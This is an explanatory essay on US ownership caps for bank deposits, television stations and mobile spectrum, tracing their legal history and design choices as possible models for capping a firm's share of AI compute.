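# Ownership caps in banking, broadcasting and spectrum as models for AI compute caps

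## What an ownership cap is and how one works

An ownership cap is a legal limit on how much of a resource or market one firm and its affiliates may hold. US law has applied such caps to bank deposits, television stations and the radio spectrum that mobile networks use. Several people, including the investor Greg Jensen, have proposed one for AI compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems. The older caps provide evidence about whether such a limit would last if a legislature passed it. They have fared very differently over decades of growing firms, new technology and regulators who disliked them.

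### Three American caps

Congress set the banking cap in 1994, when it opened the way to nationwide banking and worried about who would end up owning the banks. Federal regulators may not approve an interstate merger that would leave the buyer with more than 10% of all deposits at insured US banks. That number is written into the statute and is still in force. A separate, newer limit bars any merger that would take one financial company above 10% of the sector's total liabilities, meaning what its companies owe. PRIA's *New Cap Bars Banks From Topping $2.38 Trillion* (2026), a summary of a federal notice, gives that total as about $23.8 trillion for the year from July 2026.

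In television, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of broadcasting and spectrum, bars any firm from owning stations with a combined national audience reach above 39%. National audience reach is the percentage of US television households in the markets where the firm owns stations, whether or not they watch. In 2004, Congress told the FCC to set the cap at 39%. The FCC (2026) has repealed the cap, effective January 11, 2027, unless a court intervenes. *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion* (Jacobson, 2026) reported challenges to the repeal in two federal appeals courts.

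In 1994 the FCC barred any one carrier from holding more than 45 megahertz of mobile spectrum in the same area. It later raised the limit to 55 megahertz, then dropped the cap at the start of 2003. It now uses a spectrum screen, which triggers closer review of holdings above a certain level but does not prohibit them. That level is about one-third of the spectrum suitable for mobile service, or 385 of 1,123 megahertz in most of the country, according to the FCC's *Applications of AT&T Mobility II LLC and EchoStar Corporation* (2026), its order approving a large sale of licences.

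| Resource | Most one firm may hold | Who set the number | What triggers the cap | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank deposits | 10% of US deposits | Congress, by statute (1994) | An interstate merger or acquisition | In force |
| Television stations | 39% national audience reach | FCC rule, at a level Congress directed (2004) | Grant, transfer or assignment of a licence | In force until January 11, 2027; repeal under challenge in court |
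| Mobile spectrum | 45 megahertz in one area, later 55 | FCC rule (1994) | Acquisition of licences | No cap since 2003; a screen at about one-third triggers review |

### The six parts of a cap

Suppose a country's data centres hold the equivalent of 10 million reference chips, and a company called Halden owns 1.5 million of them. A new law forbids any company to hold more than 20% of the country's compute. Halden's share is 15% by this count, but whether it is safely under the cap depends on choices that the 20% figure doesn't show.

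One choice in designing a cap is what to count. Halden also rents 400,000 chips from another company. Its share is 15% if the law counts the chips a company owns, and 19% if it counts the chips a company uses. The television rule counts all the households in a station's market, whether or not they watch the station. The FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026), the July draft of its repeal order, cites a complaint from the broadcasters' trade association that in any given minute of 2024, even in prime time, only a single-digit percentage of Americans was watching a broadcast station. The rule also counts only half the households for a station on an ultra-high-frequency (UHF) channel, a concession to weak analogue signals known as the UHF discount. A firm that owned only UHF stations could therefore cover 78% of US households and still comply.

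A cap also needs a denominator, the total against which the law measures a firm's share. Suppose all of Halden's chips sit in large data centres, which hold 7.5 million of the country's 10 million chips. Halden has 20% of the chips in large data centres, which puts it at the limit, but only 6% of a world total of 25 million. The choice of denominator mattered in March 2026, when FCC staff let the station group Nexstar buy its rival TEGNA. The FCC observed that Nexstar would own less than 15% of television stations, but the deal broke the official 39% limit, which is measured by households within reach. The denominator can also change over time. A 2026 draft order on a coming spectrum auction would add 160 megahertz to the screen's total, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Because the screen is set at one-third of that total, every carrier could hold roughly 53 megahertz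 more in each area before a review began.

The main point of dispute is the level of the cap. A 20% cap would limit Halden to 2 million chips, while a 15% cap would limit it to 1.5 million and bar it from buying any more chips from rivals.

Halden also owns 30% of a smaller company, Brook, which has 600,000 chips. An attribution rule decides whose holdings count as belonging to one firm. If the rule counts all the chips of any company in which Halden owns more than 25%, Halden holds 2.1 million chips, or 21%, and is over the limit. If only majority control counts, Brook's chips are excluded and Halden holds 15%. If holdings count in proportion to the stake, Halden holds 16.8%. The television rule covers "all parties under common control" and also the interests of stockholders, officers and directors. Broadcasters still found a way around it through partner companies, which are separately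 owned and hold the licences for stations that the larger firm largely runs under contract.

What triggers a cap may matter more than its level. Some caps, including the 10% deposit cap, apply only when a firm buys another. A stricter design would also cover organic growth, which means winning customers or building capacity. Under a 20% cap of this stricter kind, Halden could buy 500,000 chips from competitors or build 625,000. It could build more than it could buy because new chips enlarge the national total as well as its own holdings. In general, a firm that holds H out of a total T under a cap of share c can buy cT − H or build (cT − H) ÷ (1 − c). The gap is much larger if the cap covers only purchases. Halden could then build 5 million chips and legally hold 6.5 million out of 15 million, or 43%, though it could no longer buy a competitor.

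Few legislators want to punish a firm for attracting customers or for changes it did not cause, which is a reason for a purchase-only trigger. Congress drew a similar line in television. Gomez (2026) explains in her dissent from the repeal, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, that a broadcaster that passes 39% by acquiring a licence has two years to come back under it, while one that passes 39% because the population of its markets grew does not have to.

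The last part of a cap is who may grant exceptions or change the number. Halden wants to rescue a failing rival that has 700,000 chips, which would take Halden's share to 22%. If the regulator can issue a waiver (permission for one firm to exceed a rule that stays in force for everyone else), Halden needs to persuade an agency. If not, it needs an act of the legislature. Nexstar got its waiver from the FCC's Media Bureau, a staff office. The FCC treats the 39% cap as an agency rule that it may modify, while Gomez treats it as a limit that only Congress can lift. That question has been open for the 22 years the cap has stood.

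### Share caps, fixed caps and triggers

Halden's 20% limit is a share cap, meaning a percentage of a total. The legislature could instead have written a fixed cap of 2 million chips, which would set the same limit on the day the law passes. If the industry then doubles, the country has 20 million chips and Halden, growing at the same pace as everyone else, has 3 million. Halden still holds 15% of the total, below a share cap that has risen to 4 million chips, but it would be 1 million chips over the fixed cap.

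So a fixed cap becomes tighter as the industry grows, without a vote or a new argument for tightening it. Its designers may want this if they are worried about absolute size. But more firms reach the cap every year, and each then has a reason to lobby against it. A share cap avoids this, but it lets a firm grow to any size as long as it grows no faster than the rest of the industry. A firm can also exceed a share cap without adding any chips, if the industry's total shrinks. If Halden's competitors switch off 3 million of the original 10 million chips, Halden's 1.5 million chips go from 15% of the total to 21%.

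To enforce a fixed cap, a regulator has to know what one firm holds, while a share cap also requires an up-to-date total of what everyone holds. The limit on financial liabilities, for example, depends on an official total that expires each year; the present one runs to June 30, 2027.

Either kind of number can serve as a cap or as a trigger for review. If 20% is a cap, the regulator must refuse Halden's 22% purchase unless it has the power to waive the cap. If 20% is a trigger, the regulator must review the purchase but may then approve it. The FCC approved AT&T's 2026 acquisition of spectrum from EchoStar, a satellite and wireless company, even though the deal put AT&T at or above the total-spectrum trigger in ten local markets. The deal also left AT&T with a third or more of the spectrum below one gigahertz, the frequencies that carry furthest, in 354 markets covering about 65% of the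 US population. The FCC wrote that its screens "are not a hard cap" and found little risk to competition.

### Fixed rule or case-by-case review

Instead of applying a fixed cap, a regulator can review each transaction on its facts. Lawyers have long argued over versions of this choice, and the usual case for a cap begins with predictability. Under a cap, Halden's lawyers can work out in an afternoon whether a purchase is legal, and a firm that knows it would be refused does not apply.

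A fixed number should also take less work to enforce, but only for deals that exceed it. AT&T and EchoStar filed their applications in September 2025 and got a decision in May 2026, after FCC staff had examined rivals' coverage, spectrum and market shares in the markets that the screen had flagged. Checking whether a deal exceeds a fixed number requires no such examination, though the FCC still reviews television deals that fall below the 39% cap.

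The argument about lobbying probably matters most for a cap's survival. A firm that wants to exceed a fixed cap has to get the rule changed for everybody, in public, often against competitors who like it as it is. Under case-by-case review, it needs only its own deal approved. Such review also gives the regulator more bargaining power. Manfredi (2026), in *FCC Killed the Broadcast TV Ownership Cap*, reported one expert's warning that ending the cap would allow the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, to shake down broadcasters. This is a prediction about one official, but any applicant depends on the goodwill of whoever decides when there is no fixed limit. Easy waivers bring the same problem back, and Nexstar won its approval while the 39% limit was still in force. A fixed cap therefore protects against deal-by-deal lobbying only to the extent that waivers are hard to get.

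The first objection to a fixed number is that it is arbitrary. The television limit was 35% until 2003, when the FCC voted for 45%. Congress then settled on 39%, a figure that no theory of media markets yields. According to TV Technology's *FCC Votes to Modify TV Station Ownership Caps*, Carr called the cap a "blunt instrument" and said that a deal above it might be good or bad. The same is true of any threshold, including a speed limit, and does not by itself show that judging each deal individually would produce fewer mistakes.

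The objection that numerical caps go out of date is harder to answer. In its draft, the FCC argued that television networks once needed local stations to reach viewers but can now use their own streaming services, so a cap on stations limits control over a route that fewer viewers use. Gomez replied that broadcasting is still free, nearly universal and vital in emergencies. Even if the FCC is right about streaming, a legislature could change what the cap counts. Review also needs updating, since the spectrum screen works only while the FCC keeps revising the list of bands in its total. But an agency can revise a screen as part of its routine work, while changing a number in a statute requires a legislative majority, which may take decades to form.

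### What a cap is for

People who support the same cap often have different aims. The most obvious is competition. In spectrum, the FCC worries that a carrier with too much of it could keep rivals from expanding or raise their costs. Another aim is financial stability, since a bank with a tenth of the sector's liabilities could do enormous damage by failing, even if it had many competitors. Television caps have mostly served to protect diversity of voices and what the FCC calls localism, the duty of stations to serve their own communities. Some caps are also meant to limit private political power, out of fear that an owner could become so large that officials hesitate to refuse it anything. The FCC already referred to avoiding "concentration of control" in its 1941 rules.

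A cap can succeed at one of these aims and fail at another. In 2003 the FCC concluded that a national television cap was unnecessary for competition or for diversity of voices, but it kept one to stop the big networks from dominating the independently owned stations that carry their programmes. Yet the FCC's 2026 figures show that each of the four major networks reaches only 19% to 24% of the national audience through its own stations, with the UHF discount applied. The firms that had come up against the limit were station groups such as Nexstar, which negotiate with the networks to carry their programmes.

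Whether a percentage cap is adequate also depends on its aim. If no firm may hold more than 20% of a country's compute by any route, at least five firms must share it, and a 10% cap would require at least ten. The television cap doesn't guarantee a minimum number of owners, because several owners can reach the same household and their percentages add up to far more than 100. Five holders of compute might be enough for someone who wants competition in AI. But a 20% cap doesn't address the worry about what a single company could do with 2 million chips, because it lets Halden hold that many, and more each year that the industry grows.

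## Broadcasting, 1941 to 2004: from counting stations to 39% of households

The television limit is the oldest of the three caps. The FCC adopted it in 1941, when commercial television was just starting, and the limit has since changed from three stations to 39% of the country's television households. Since 1984 the FCC has usually wanted to raise the limit or remove it. Congress has intervened three times, twice to keep the FCC from loosening the limit as much as it wanted.

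| Year | Limit on one owner | Who chose it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 3 stations | FCC | FCC raised it in 1944 |
| 1944 | 5 stations | FCC | FCC raised it in 1954 |
| 1954 | 7 stations | FCC | Lasted about three decades |
| 1984 | 12 stations for six years, then no limit | FCC | Congress blocked it |
| 1985 | 12 stations and 25% of households | FCC | Lasted until 1996 |
| 1996 | 35% of households | Congress | A court told the FCC in 2002 to reconsider it |
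| 2003 | 45% of households | FCC | A court suspended it the day before it took effect |
| 2004 | 39% of households | Congress | FCC repeal due to take effect in January 2027 |

### Three, five, then seven stations

In 1941 the FCC barred any person or group from running more than one television station in an area or more than three in the country. *The FCC Lacks Statutory Authority...* (2025), by the lawyers Shanmugam and Marks, traces the rule's history and was supported by cable, satellite and other media groups with a stake in the cap. By its account, the FCC wanted to foster competition, give viewers "distinct and separate" viewpoints from different parts of the country and avoid concentrated control. The FCC raised the national limit to five stations in 1944 and seven in 1954.

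These reasons support having a limit, but they support a limit of three stations about as well as one of five or seven. The FCC had to judge how much ownership was too much, and to keep revising that judgment as the industry grew.

The limit survived its first big legal challenge. Storer Broadcasting already owned five television stations and had applied for another. The FCC wrote the five-station limit into its rules and, on the same day, dismissed Storer's application without a hearing. Storer objected that the Communications Act entitles an applicant to a "full hearing" before the FCC refuses a licence. An appeals court agreed and held the limit invalid, but its ruling was overturned in 1956.

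The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Storer Broadcasting Co.* (1956), holding that the right to a hearing does not take away the FCC's power to make general rules, including a rule that announces in advance how many stations one owner may have. But the Court read the rules as allowing an owner at the limit to get a full hearing by applying with adequate reasons for the FCC to waive or change the rule. When the case returned to the appeals court, Bazelon (1956), in *Storer Broadcasting Company v. United States of America*, summarized the Supreme Court's holding that the denial "was not absolute, and hence not fatal".

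This cap was lawful because applicants could seek a waiver, even though waivers make a cap easier to escape. That reasoning applies to a cap an agency sets under a statute that guarantees applicants a hearing. Congress created that guarantee, so it could presumably set a cap with no exceptions.

### The attempt to end the limit in 1984

The seven-station limit lasted about thirty years. In 1984 the FCC looked at how technology had changed the media and voted to phase the limit out. Owners could have up to 12 stations for six years, after which there would be no national limit.

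*Fox Television Stations v. FCC* (2002), a later ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sets out the FCC's reasoning for ending the limit. The FCC argued that diversity of viewpoints matters only locally. A viewer in Denver can't watch a local station in Boston, so a firm that owns one station in each city hasn't reduced the number of voices available in either. The FCC added that the country as a whole had an "abundance of independently owned mass media outlets". It also concluded that the change would not make the markets for national advertising or local advertising slots less competitive.

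This is a good argument about how much choice each viewer has, but it is a weaker answer to the worry that one owner could use stations in fifty cities to promote a political cause. The FCC replied that group owners were unlikely to impose a "monolithic" point of view on their stations, which is a prediction about how owners would behave. If that prediction turned out to be wrong, the country would have fewer independent editors even though each viewer had as many channels as before.

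Congress blocked the plan within the year through a supplemental appropriations act. The FCC then took what it called "a more cautious approach". It kept the limit of 12 stations, dropped the expiry date, and also barred any owner's stations from reaching more than 25% of the national audience.

This was the first time the FCC had limited television ownership by percentage. A station count gives a station in New York the same weight as one in a small town. Twelve stations would reach well over a quarter of American households in the twelve largest markets, but hardly any in the twelve smallest. A percentage of households comes closer to measuring influence, though owners can look for ways to lower the calculated figure.

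### How the FCC counts households

The FCC calculates a firm's national audience reach by adding up the shares of US television households in the markets where the firm has stations. It counts each market once, even if the firm has several stations there, and since 1985 it has applied the UHF discount.

Suppose a broadcaster called Larkfield has one very-high-frequency (VHF) station in a market with 6% of the country's television households, one UHF station in a market with 4%, and two VHF stations in a market with 3%. Its stations cover 13% of households, but its official reach is 6 + 2 + 3 = 11% because the FCC counts only half the households in the UHF station's market. The second station in the 3% market adds nothing because the FCC has already counted the households there.

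The UHF discount had a technical basis. Analogue television used VHF channels (2 to 13) and UHF channels (14 and above). UHF signals generally covered less ground and were more easily blocked by hills and buildings, so many households in a UHF station's market couldn't get a decent picture. Counting every household in the market would have overstated the station's audience. The FCC chose a flat 50% discount, which is easy to apply but doesn't reflect how far each station's signal reached. The discount remained in place after the weakness it was meant to correct was gone, and station groups later used it to grow.

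Because each market counted only once toward the cap, a company could own a second station in a city without raising its official reach. In July 2003, when it looked as if News Corporation might have to get back under 35%, the Los Angeles Times' *Media Owners May Have to Sell* explained how the company could comply while keeping the same number of stations. It could swap its six smallest stations for a rival's stations in cities where it already owned one, which would lower its official reach. NBC had already added a Spanish-language Telemundo station in Los Angeles without raising its reach.

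So the national limit gave a large owner a reason to acquire another station in a city it already served, as far as separate local limits allowed. The rule was meant to protect diversity of voices, but the FCC argued in 1984 that a merger could reduce a viewer's choice only within a local market.

### Why the 35% limit lost in court

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 loosened ownership rules across broadcasting and cable. It required the FCC to abolish the 12-station limit and raise the audience limit from 25% to 35%, and the FCC promptly did so. The Act also required the FCC to review all its ownership rules every two years, decide whether each was still "necessary in the public interest as the result of competition", and repeal or modify any that no longer served the public interest.

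The requirement to review the cap every two years probably weakened it more than raising it by ten percentage points did. Before 1996, opponents had to persuade the FCC or Congress to end the limit. Afterward, the FCC had to justify keeping it at each review, and anyone who disliked the result could sue.

The FCC began its first review in 1998 and, after Congress told it to finish, completed it in 2000. It kept the 35% limit, saying it needed more time to see the effects of the 1996 changes.

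In the meantime, two of the largest owners went over the limit. Viacom bought CBS in 2000, which gave it a reach of 41%, according to PBS. The FCC approved the purchase but gave Viacom 12 months to comply. News Corporation, the parent of Fox, went over by buying Chris-Craft Industries. The Los Angeles Times reported that both companies got waivers and had expanded because they expected looser rules. If the rules didn't change, each might have to sell stations.

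Fox, NBC, Viacom and CBS challenged the limit in court. The National Association of Broadcasters, the networks' own affiliates, a consumer federation and a church group joined the case to defend it. Affiliates are separately owned stations that carry a network's programmes. They feared that a network with more stations of its own would need them less and could dictate terms to them.

In February 2002 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FCC's decision to keep the limit was "arbitrary and capricious and contrary to law". Its main objection, as it later summarised in *Sinclair Broadcast Group, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, was that a "wait-and-see approach" did not fit a statute requiring the agency to act promptly. The court did not find the limit unconstitutional, although some press accounts said it had. It left the limit in place and, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the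 Press reported in *Appellate panel strikes down media-ownership restrictions* (2002), ordered the FCC to reconsider.

Defenders of the limit asked for a rehearing, arguing that the court owed the 35% figure some deference because Congress had picked it. That June, the D.C. Circuit replied that the figure had no special protection, since Congress had also told the FCC to review it. If Congress had wanted to shield the limit from review, the judges wrote, "it need only have enshrined the 35% cap in the statute itself".

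The court found that the FCC hadn't given adequate reasons for keeping the 35% cap, but it did not say that 35% was too low. An agency may have good evidence that some national limit is useful and still be unable to show why the limit should be 35% and not 40%. Waiting for evidence would be sensible, but the court read the 1996 Act as ruling that out.

### The 45% rule and the revolt against it

On June 2, 2003, the FCC voted along party lines to raise the limit to 45%. In a statement published with the order, one commissioner in the majority called the decision particularly difficult. The commissioner wrote that the affiliates had made "a compelling case" for keeping a national limit, because a balance between networks and affiliates helps stations serve their own communities. But two networks already reached about 40% of the country, and the commissioner saw too little evidence that this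 had done "actual and significant harm". The FCC's chairman, Michael Powell, argued that broadcasters needed room to compete with cable, satellite and the internet.

The commissioner's reasoning explains why the FCC rejected both 35% and outright repeal, but not why the new limit should be 45%, a level that neither network had reached. In *Statement of Commissioner Jonathan S. Adelstein, Dissenting*, Adelstein, one of the dissenting commissioners, called the order a "sweeping and destructive rollback" of consumer protections.

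In 2003 the FCC still favoured fixed limits. The same order set new ones on owning newspapers, television and radio stations in the same market (Federal Register, 2003). The FCC conceded that these limits might be too strict or too loose in a given market. But it said that fixed limits gave companies the "certainty and predictability" they needed to plan, and that case-by-case review of mergers below the limits would create uncertainty. In 2026 it would replace the national television limit with case-by-case review.

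The 45% limit met fierce opposition from local broadcasters, consumer groups and senators from both parties. Shanmugam and Marks cite a government count of more than 500,000 public comments. Capitol Broadcasting Company's *Senate Seals 39% Ownership Cap With Vote* (2004) presents the local owners' argument that any increase from 35% would give too much power to national networks and large corporations.

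Bills in Congress differed on both the limit and the UHF discount. The Congressional Research Service (2003) listed one bill to keep the limit at 35% and another to write 45% into law. The 45% bill would have done the same for the UHF discount, while a Senate bill would have ended the discount immediately for new licence transfers and in 2008 for everyone.

In July the House passed a spending bill that blocked the 45% rule for a year, and President Bush's aides threatened that he would veto any reversal. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the new rules on September 3, one day before they were due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 45% limit never came into force. Later in September the Senate voted to overturn the FCC's whole ownership decision.

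### Was 39% chosen to protect two companies?

By November, House and Senate negotiators had agreed to restore the 35% limit in a $330 billion spending bill. Less than a week later, the White House used its veto threat to reopen the deal. Ted Stevens, the Republican who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, agreed to 39%.

Critics immediately said the 39% cap had been chosen to suit Viacom and News Corporation. PBS NewsHour's *White House, Congress Reach Compromise on FCC Rule* (2003) quotes Gene Kimmelman of Consumers Union calling it "a backroom deal to let the two largest networks keep all of their stations".

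The figures fit the charge very well. In July, the Los Angeles Times had put Viacom at 39% of households with 39 stations, and News Corporation at about 38% with 37. PBS NewsHour put both at around 39% in November. NBC was at about 35% and ABC at about 25%, so neither had much to fear from the old limit. If these numbers are right, 39% was the lowest whole number that would let the two largest owners keep all their stations.

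A return to 35% would have forced News Corporation and Viacom to sell stations at a loss. The Los Angeles Times calculated that News Corporation could comply by selling its six smallest stations, and Viacom by selling its 13 smallest. Broadcasting & Cable's *Station-Cap Roulette Now Lands on 39%* said that each would have to sell one or two. The two estimates are compatible, since one station in a big city counts as much toward the cap as several in small ones. Buyers would have known that the companies had to sell, and a source at News Corporation expected the company to lose millions of dollars.

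The 39% limit certainly spared both companies a forced sale, and it was probably chosen for that reason. Broadcasting & Cable noted that the number "conveniently" spared them, but described the deal as the White House splitting the difference between 35% and 45%. The midpoint is 40%, which would also have spared both companies, so neither explanation by itself accounts for the last percentage point. Most likely, opponents of the FCC pushed the number down until the next step would have forced a sale, though none of the negotiators seems to have said so publicly.

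The deal also constrained the two companies, which kept what they had but couldn't buy a station in any new market without giving something up. Their smaller rivals still had room to grow under the cap, about four percentage points for NBC and fourteen for ABC. Broadcasting & Cable expected the big networks to see the agreement as a defeat because it would make the limit permanent, but Rupert Murdoch, News Corporation's chairman, told shareholders that "on the face of it, it suits us just fine".

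A limit set at the size of the largest firms is much easier to pass than one that forces them to shrink, because no firm has to sell anything and those with the most money to spend on lobbying lose only future growth. But it can do little about concentration that already worries people. Senator Byron Dorgan and others who wanted a 35% cap were furious about this, and about the White House undoing a deal that both chambers' negotiators had accepted.

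### What Congress wrote into the 2004 act

The Senate passed the spending bill on January 22, 2004, and it became law as the Consolidated Appropriations Act. The act required the FCC to "modify its rules" to set the television ownership limit at 39% of households. Owners that exceeded the limit by acquiring licences had two years to comply.

The act also closed off two routes by which the FCC might have dropped the limit. The FCC can forbear from applying a rule when it finds that doing so is consistent with the public interest, but Congress barred it from using this power for owners above 39%. Congress also exempted the 39% limit from the periodic review of ownership rules, which had led to the 35% limit's defeat in court, and changed that review from every two years to every four (Congressional Research Service, 2004).

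The affiliates accepted a cap four percentage points higher than they wanted so that they would not have to fight over it at the FCC every two years. The National Association of Broadcasters said it would have preferred 35% but accepted 39% because it would be permanent. Alan Frank, who chaired the affiliates' alliance, called it "a tough compromise" that they would "reluctantly support".

Stevens predicted that the change would also make the cap easier to defend in court, because opponents would be "attacking a statute of Congress instead of an FCC rule" and judges would apply a different standard. The Third Circuit drew this distinction in 2004. When it ruled on the rest of the FCC's 2003 order, it told the agency to "justify or modify its approach to setting numerical limits", according to the Congressional Research Service, but it treated 39% as a directive from Congress.

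The 39% figure was as arbitrary as 35% or 45%, but Congress set it. An agency must give a court reasons for its number and for rejecting the alternatives, while Congress can choose a number because enough members will vote for it. An arbitrary figure is therefore less likely to be struck down in court if it is in a statute than if it is in an agency's rules.

Congress ordered the FCC to change its rule so that no one could own stations reaching more than 39% of households. It didn't impose the limit on owners directly, as the D.C. Circuit had suggested in 2002. The FCC's *National Broadcast Television Ownership Rules* (2007) belatedly put the new figure into the agency's rulebook. People at the time thought the FCC couldn't change the number, but the wording of Congress's order later allowed the FCC to argue that it could change the rule again.

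### Radio without a national cap

For years, national limits allowed one owner no more than seven AM and seven FM radio stations. By the mid-1990s the limits had risen to 20 of each. The 1996 Act abolished the national limits and relaxed, but did not remove, the local limits on how many stations one firm could own in a single market.

Radio then consolidated quickly. Clear Channel, which became the largest owner, grew from roughly 40 stations before the Act to about 1,200 in the early 2000s. Television, which kept a national limit, changed much less. Radio World noted in its 2002 report on the Fox decision that television had not consolidated as much as radio since 1996.

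The contrast suggests that the television cap was holding firms back. Some of the difference may have other causes, because Congress loosened radio's local limits at the same time and radio stations are generally cheaper to buy. But a radio firm could hardly have grown to 1,200 stations under a limit of 40.

The effects on listeners are less clear. In its 2003 order, the FCC reviewed research on whether consolidation had changed the variety of formats, meaning types of programming such as country music or news and talk. Some studies reported more variety, but the FCC found that different ways of measuring it gave "strikingly different results", and that the studies did not reliably show that ownership was the cause. One reasonable argument is that consolidation should increase variety, because a firm with one station in a city may copy the most popular format, while a firm with five has a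 reason to make them different so they don't compete for the same listeners.

The results for playlists, the songs that stations play, were also inconclusive. Overall, the FCC concluded in 2003 that consolidation had "neither helped nor hindered" the diversity of playlists between stations. It could not find that concentration had any effect on formats, good or bad. When the FCC cited radio in 2026 as a reason to end the television cap, it called its experience since 1996 "positive", a much stronger claim than its 2003 conclusion.

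Some groups also told the FCC in 2003 that local service had suffered. The FCC replied that the alleged harm seemed to come from the national size of the large radio groups, rather than from how many stations they owned in any one city, and that national radio limits were outside the scope of its review. Congress had abolished those limits, and the review it had ordered covered only rules still in force. The FCC therefore had no rule under which it would examine the complaint most relevant to the end of the national cap.

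The FCC saw benefits in consolidation up to a point. A group with several stations can share costs and invest more in programmes, and in a competitive market it will pass some of the savings on to listeners as better service. In small markets, the FCC was willing to let one firm own up to half of the commercial stations because it feared that some would not survive alone. But it worried about what happens when competition weakens. Small owners told the FCC that dominant groups could take so much advertising revenue that independents would have to sell out to them.

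Advertising contracts also let groups gain influence over stations they did not own. Under a joint sales agreement, one station's owner sells advertising for another station and usually pays it a fixed monthly fee. The seller can often set the prices for both stations. Because a fixed fee doesn't depend on audience size, the station receiving it has less reason to compete for listeners. Before 2003, these agreements did not count towards the seller's local ownership limit. That year, the FCC began counting any radio station in the same market if the owner sold more than 15% of the station's weekly advertising time. Firms pushed over the limit had two years to end the agreements or otherwise comply.

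## Banking, 1994 to 2007: the 10% limit on national deposits

When Congress opened up banking in 1994, it created a national limit where there had been none. Two years later, it abolished the national limits on radio ownership without replacing them. Before 1994, state borders had limited banks' growth. Litan (2006) recounts in *It's Time to Let Banks (Even Big Ones) Compete* that for roughly 200 years neither the federal government nor the states let banks open branches across state lines. A company that wanted to operate in several states had to own a separate bank in each.

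The *Riegle-Neal Interstate Banking and Branching Efficiency Act of 1994* removed most of these barriers. It let a banking company with adequate capital and management buy a bank in any state. From June 1997 it also let banks in different states merge, unless one of the states had opted out. Small banks and state supervisors had opposed interstate branching, and there was a wider fear that a few very large companies would own the country's banks. Congress therefore barred buyers from using an interstate purchase to go above 10% of national deposits, or to reach 30% of the deposits in a state where both firms already operated.

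### Where the 10% came from

Litan, who was a senior antitrust official at the Justice Department when the Act passed, looked for Congress's reason for choosing 10% and found "little to go on". Congress had first considered both limits in 1991, in a bill on deposit insurance, but only the Senate passed them. The Senate committee's report that year said lifting the old restrictions was "not intended to allow large banks to acquire undue financial power". The Federal Reserve, which applies the cap, cited the same page of that report when it explained the cap's purpose in *Legal Developments* (2004), so it too seems to have had no more specific explanation.

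*H.R. 2235*, a House bill from 1993, already contained the 10% limit, and so did the Senate's version of *H.R. 3841*, the bill that became law. So, unlike television's 39%, the number doesn't seem to have come out of late bargaining.

Congress probably chose 10% because it was a round number that constrained no bank at the time. In June 1994 the largest holder of deposits, BankAmerica, had 3.7% of the national total, and NationsBank, the second largest, had 2.7%. The top five together had 12%, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Market Share Caps*. Katie Cox, who oversaw mergers at the Federal Reserve for more than 20 years, says in *Lawmakers ask how big is too big for US banks* (2023) that there was "no empirical work done to justify" the figure and that "Congress thought 10% was being generous".

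Unlike the television cap, the 10% limit left the largest firm plenty of room to grow. BankAmerica could more than double its share of national deposits before reaching the limit, so in 1994 no bank had much reason to spend money fighting it.

### How the limit works

The national limit applies when a bank holding company (a company that owns one or more banks) asks the Federal Reserve for permission to buy a bank outside its home state. It also applies when banks from different home states ask to merge. A holding company's home state is the one where its banks had the most deposits in July 1966 or, if later, when it became a holding company. Bank of America's home state is North Carolina. The limit doesn't apply to a purchase entirely within the home state, however large.

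The regulator adds up the US deposits of the buyer, the bank it wants to buy and all their insured affiliates, then divides the total by the US deposits of all insured institutions. This denominator covers banks, savings associations (thrifts) and the insured US branches of foreign banks. It leaves out credit unions and money market funds, although customers can use both much like bank accounts. If the result is above 10%, the regulator may not approve the deal. Litan notes that the Act doesn't seem to let the buyer get back under the limit by selling branches as part of the same deal.

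The Federal Reserve may ignore both the national and the state limits if the bank for sale is in default or in danger of default, or if the federal deposit insurer is assisting the purchase. Congress presumably wanted to ensure that a failing bank could find a buyer, and in a crisis the largest firms may be the only ones able to pay. Apart from this exception, the Act gives regulators no general power to waive the national limit, whereas the FCC has such a power over its television rule.

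Suppose insured institutions hold $5 trillion in deposits, and a bank called Calder has $480 billion of them, or 9.6%. Calder may buy an out-of-state bank with up to $20 billion in deposits, which would bring its share to 10%. If it instead draws $70 billion from its rivals by paying better rates, it will hold $550 billion, or 11%, without breaking any rule. It could then no longer buy any bank outside its home state unless that bank was failing.

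Calder could also make room for a bigger purchase by cutting its deposit rates and letting $30 billion move to other banks. Its share would fall to 9%, and it could then buy a bank with $50 billion in deposits. After the deal closed, it could raise its rates again and try to win back the lost customers.

The states have much more freedom over the 30% limit. A state may set a higher limit, or a lower one as long as it doesn't discriminate against out-of-state banks. Its bank supervisor may also approve a single deal above 30%. The limit doesn't apply to a buyer entering the state for the first time. According to Litan's list, at the end of 2005 Missouri's limit was 13% and Alaska's was 50%, while Hawaii, Idaho, Michigan and Utah had none.

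Several of the strictest state limits had already loosened by then. American Banker's *Anti-Bigness Sentiment Keeps Deposit-Share Caps Alive*, from around 1998, put Iowa's limit at 10% and Oklahoma's at 12.25%, while Litan's list has them at 15% and 20%. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance later counted more than 15 states that had abolished their caps within ten years, often at the request of bank lobbyists and in many cases without local press coverage. The national limit is still 10%, perhaps partly because a lobbyist can get a bill through a state legislature quietly, while a change to the national limit would involve every bank in the country.

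### Bank of America reaches the limit

Bank of America took its present form in 1998, when BankAmerica and NationsBank merged. They had been the two largest holders of deposits in 1994, and their merger created a bank with about 8.1% of the national total, the largest share any deal had produced until then.

In 2003 Bank of America applied to buy FleetBoston, a large New England bank. In its 2004 order approving the deal, the Federal Reserve calculated that Bank of America had $394.8 billion in deposits and FleetBoston $133.5 billion, out of about $5.33 trillion nationwide. The purchase would raise Bank of America's share of national deposits from 7.4% to 9.904%, roughly $5 billion short of the 10% limit.

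The merger came so close to the limit that the method of counting could decide the case. If the national total had been 1% smaller, the merger would have broken the limit. Some objectors wanted the Federal Reserve to use an annual survey that breaks deposits down by branch, which it had used in 1998. The Federal Reserve refused because the survey was more than eight months old and gave only an approximate total. The survey had been good enough for earlier deals that were clearly under 10%, but for this one the Federal Reserve used the banks' latest quarterly reports and worked out a formula with the deposit insurer's staff.

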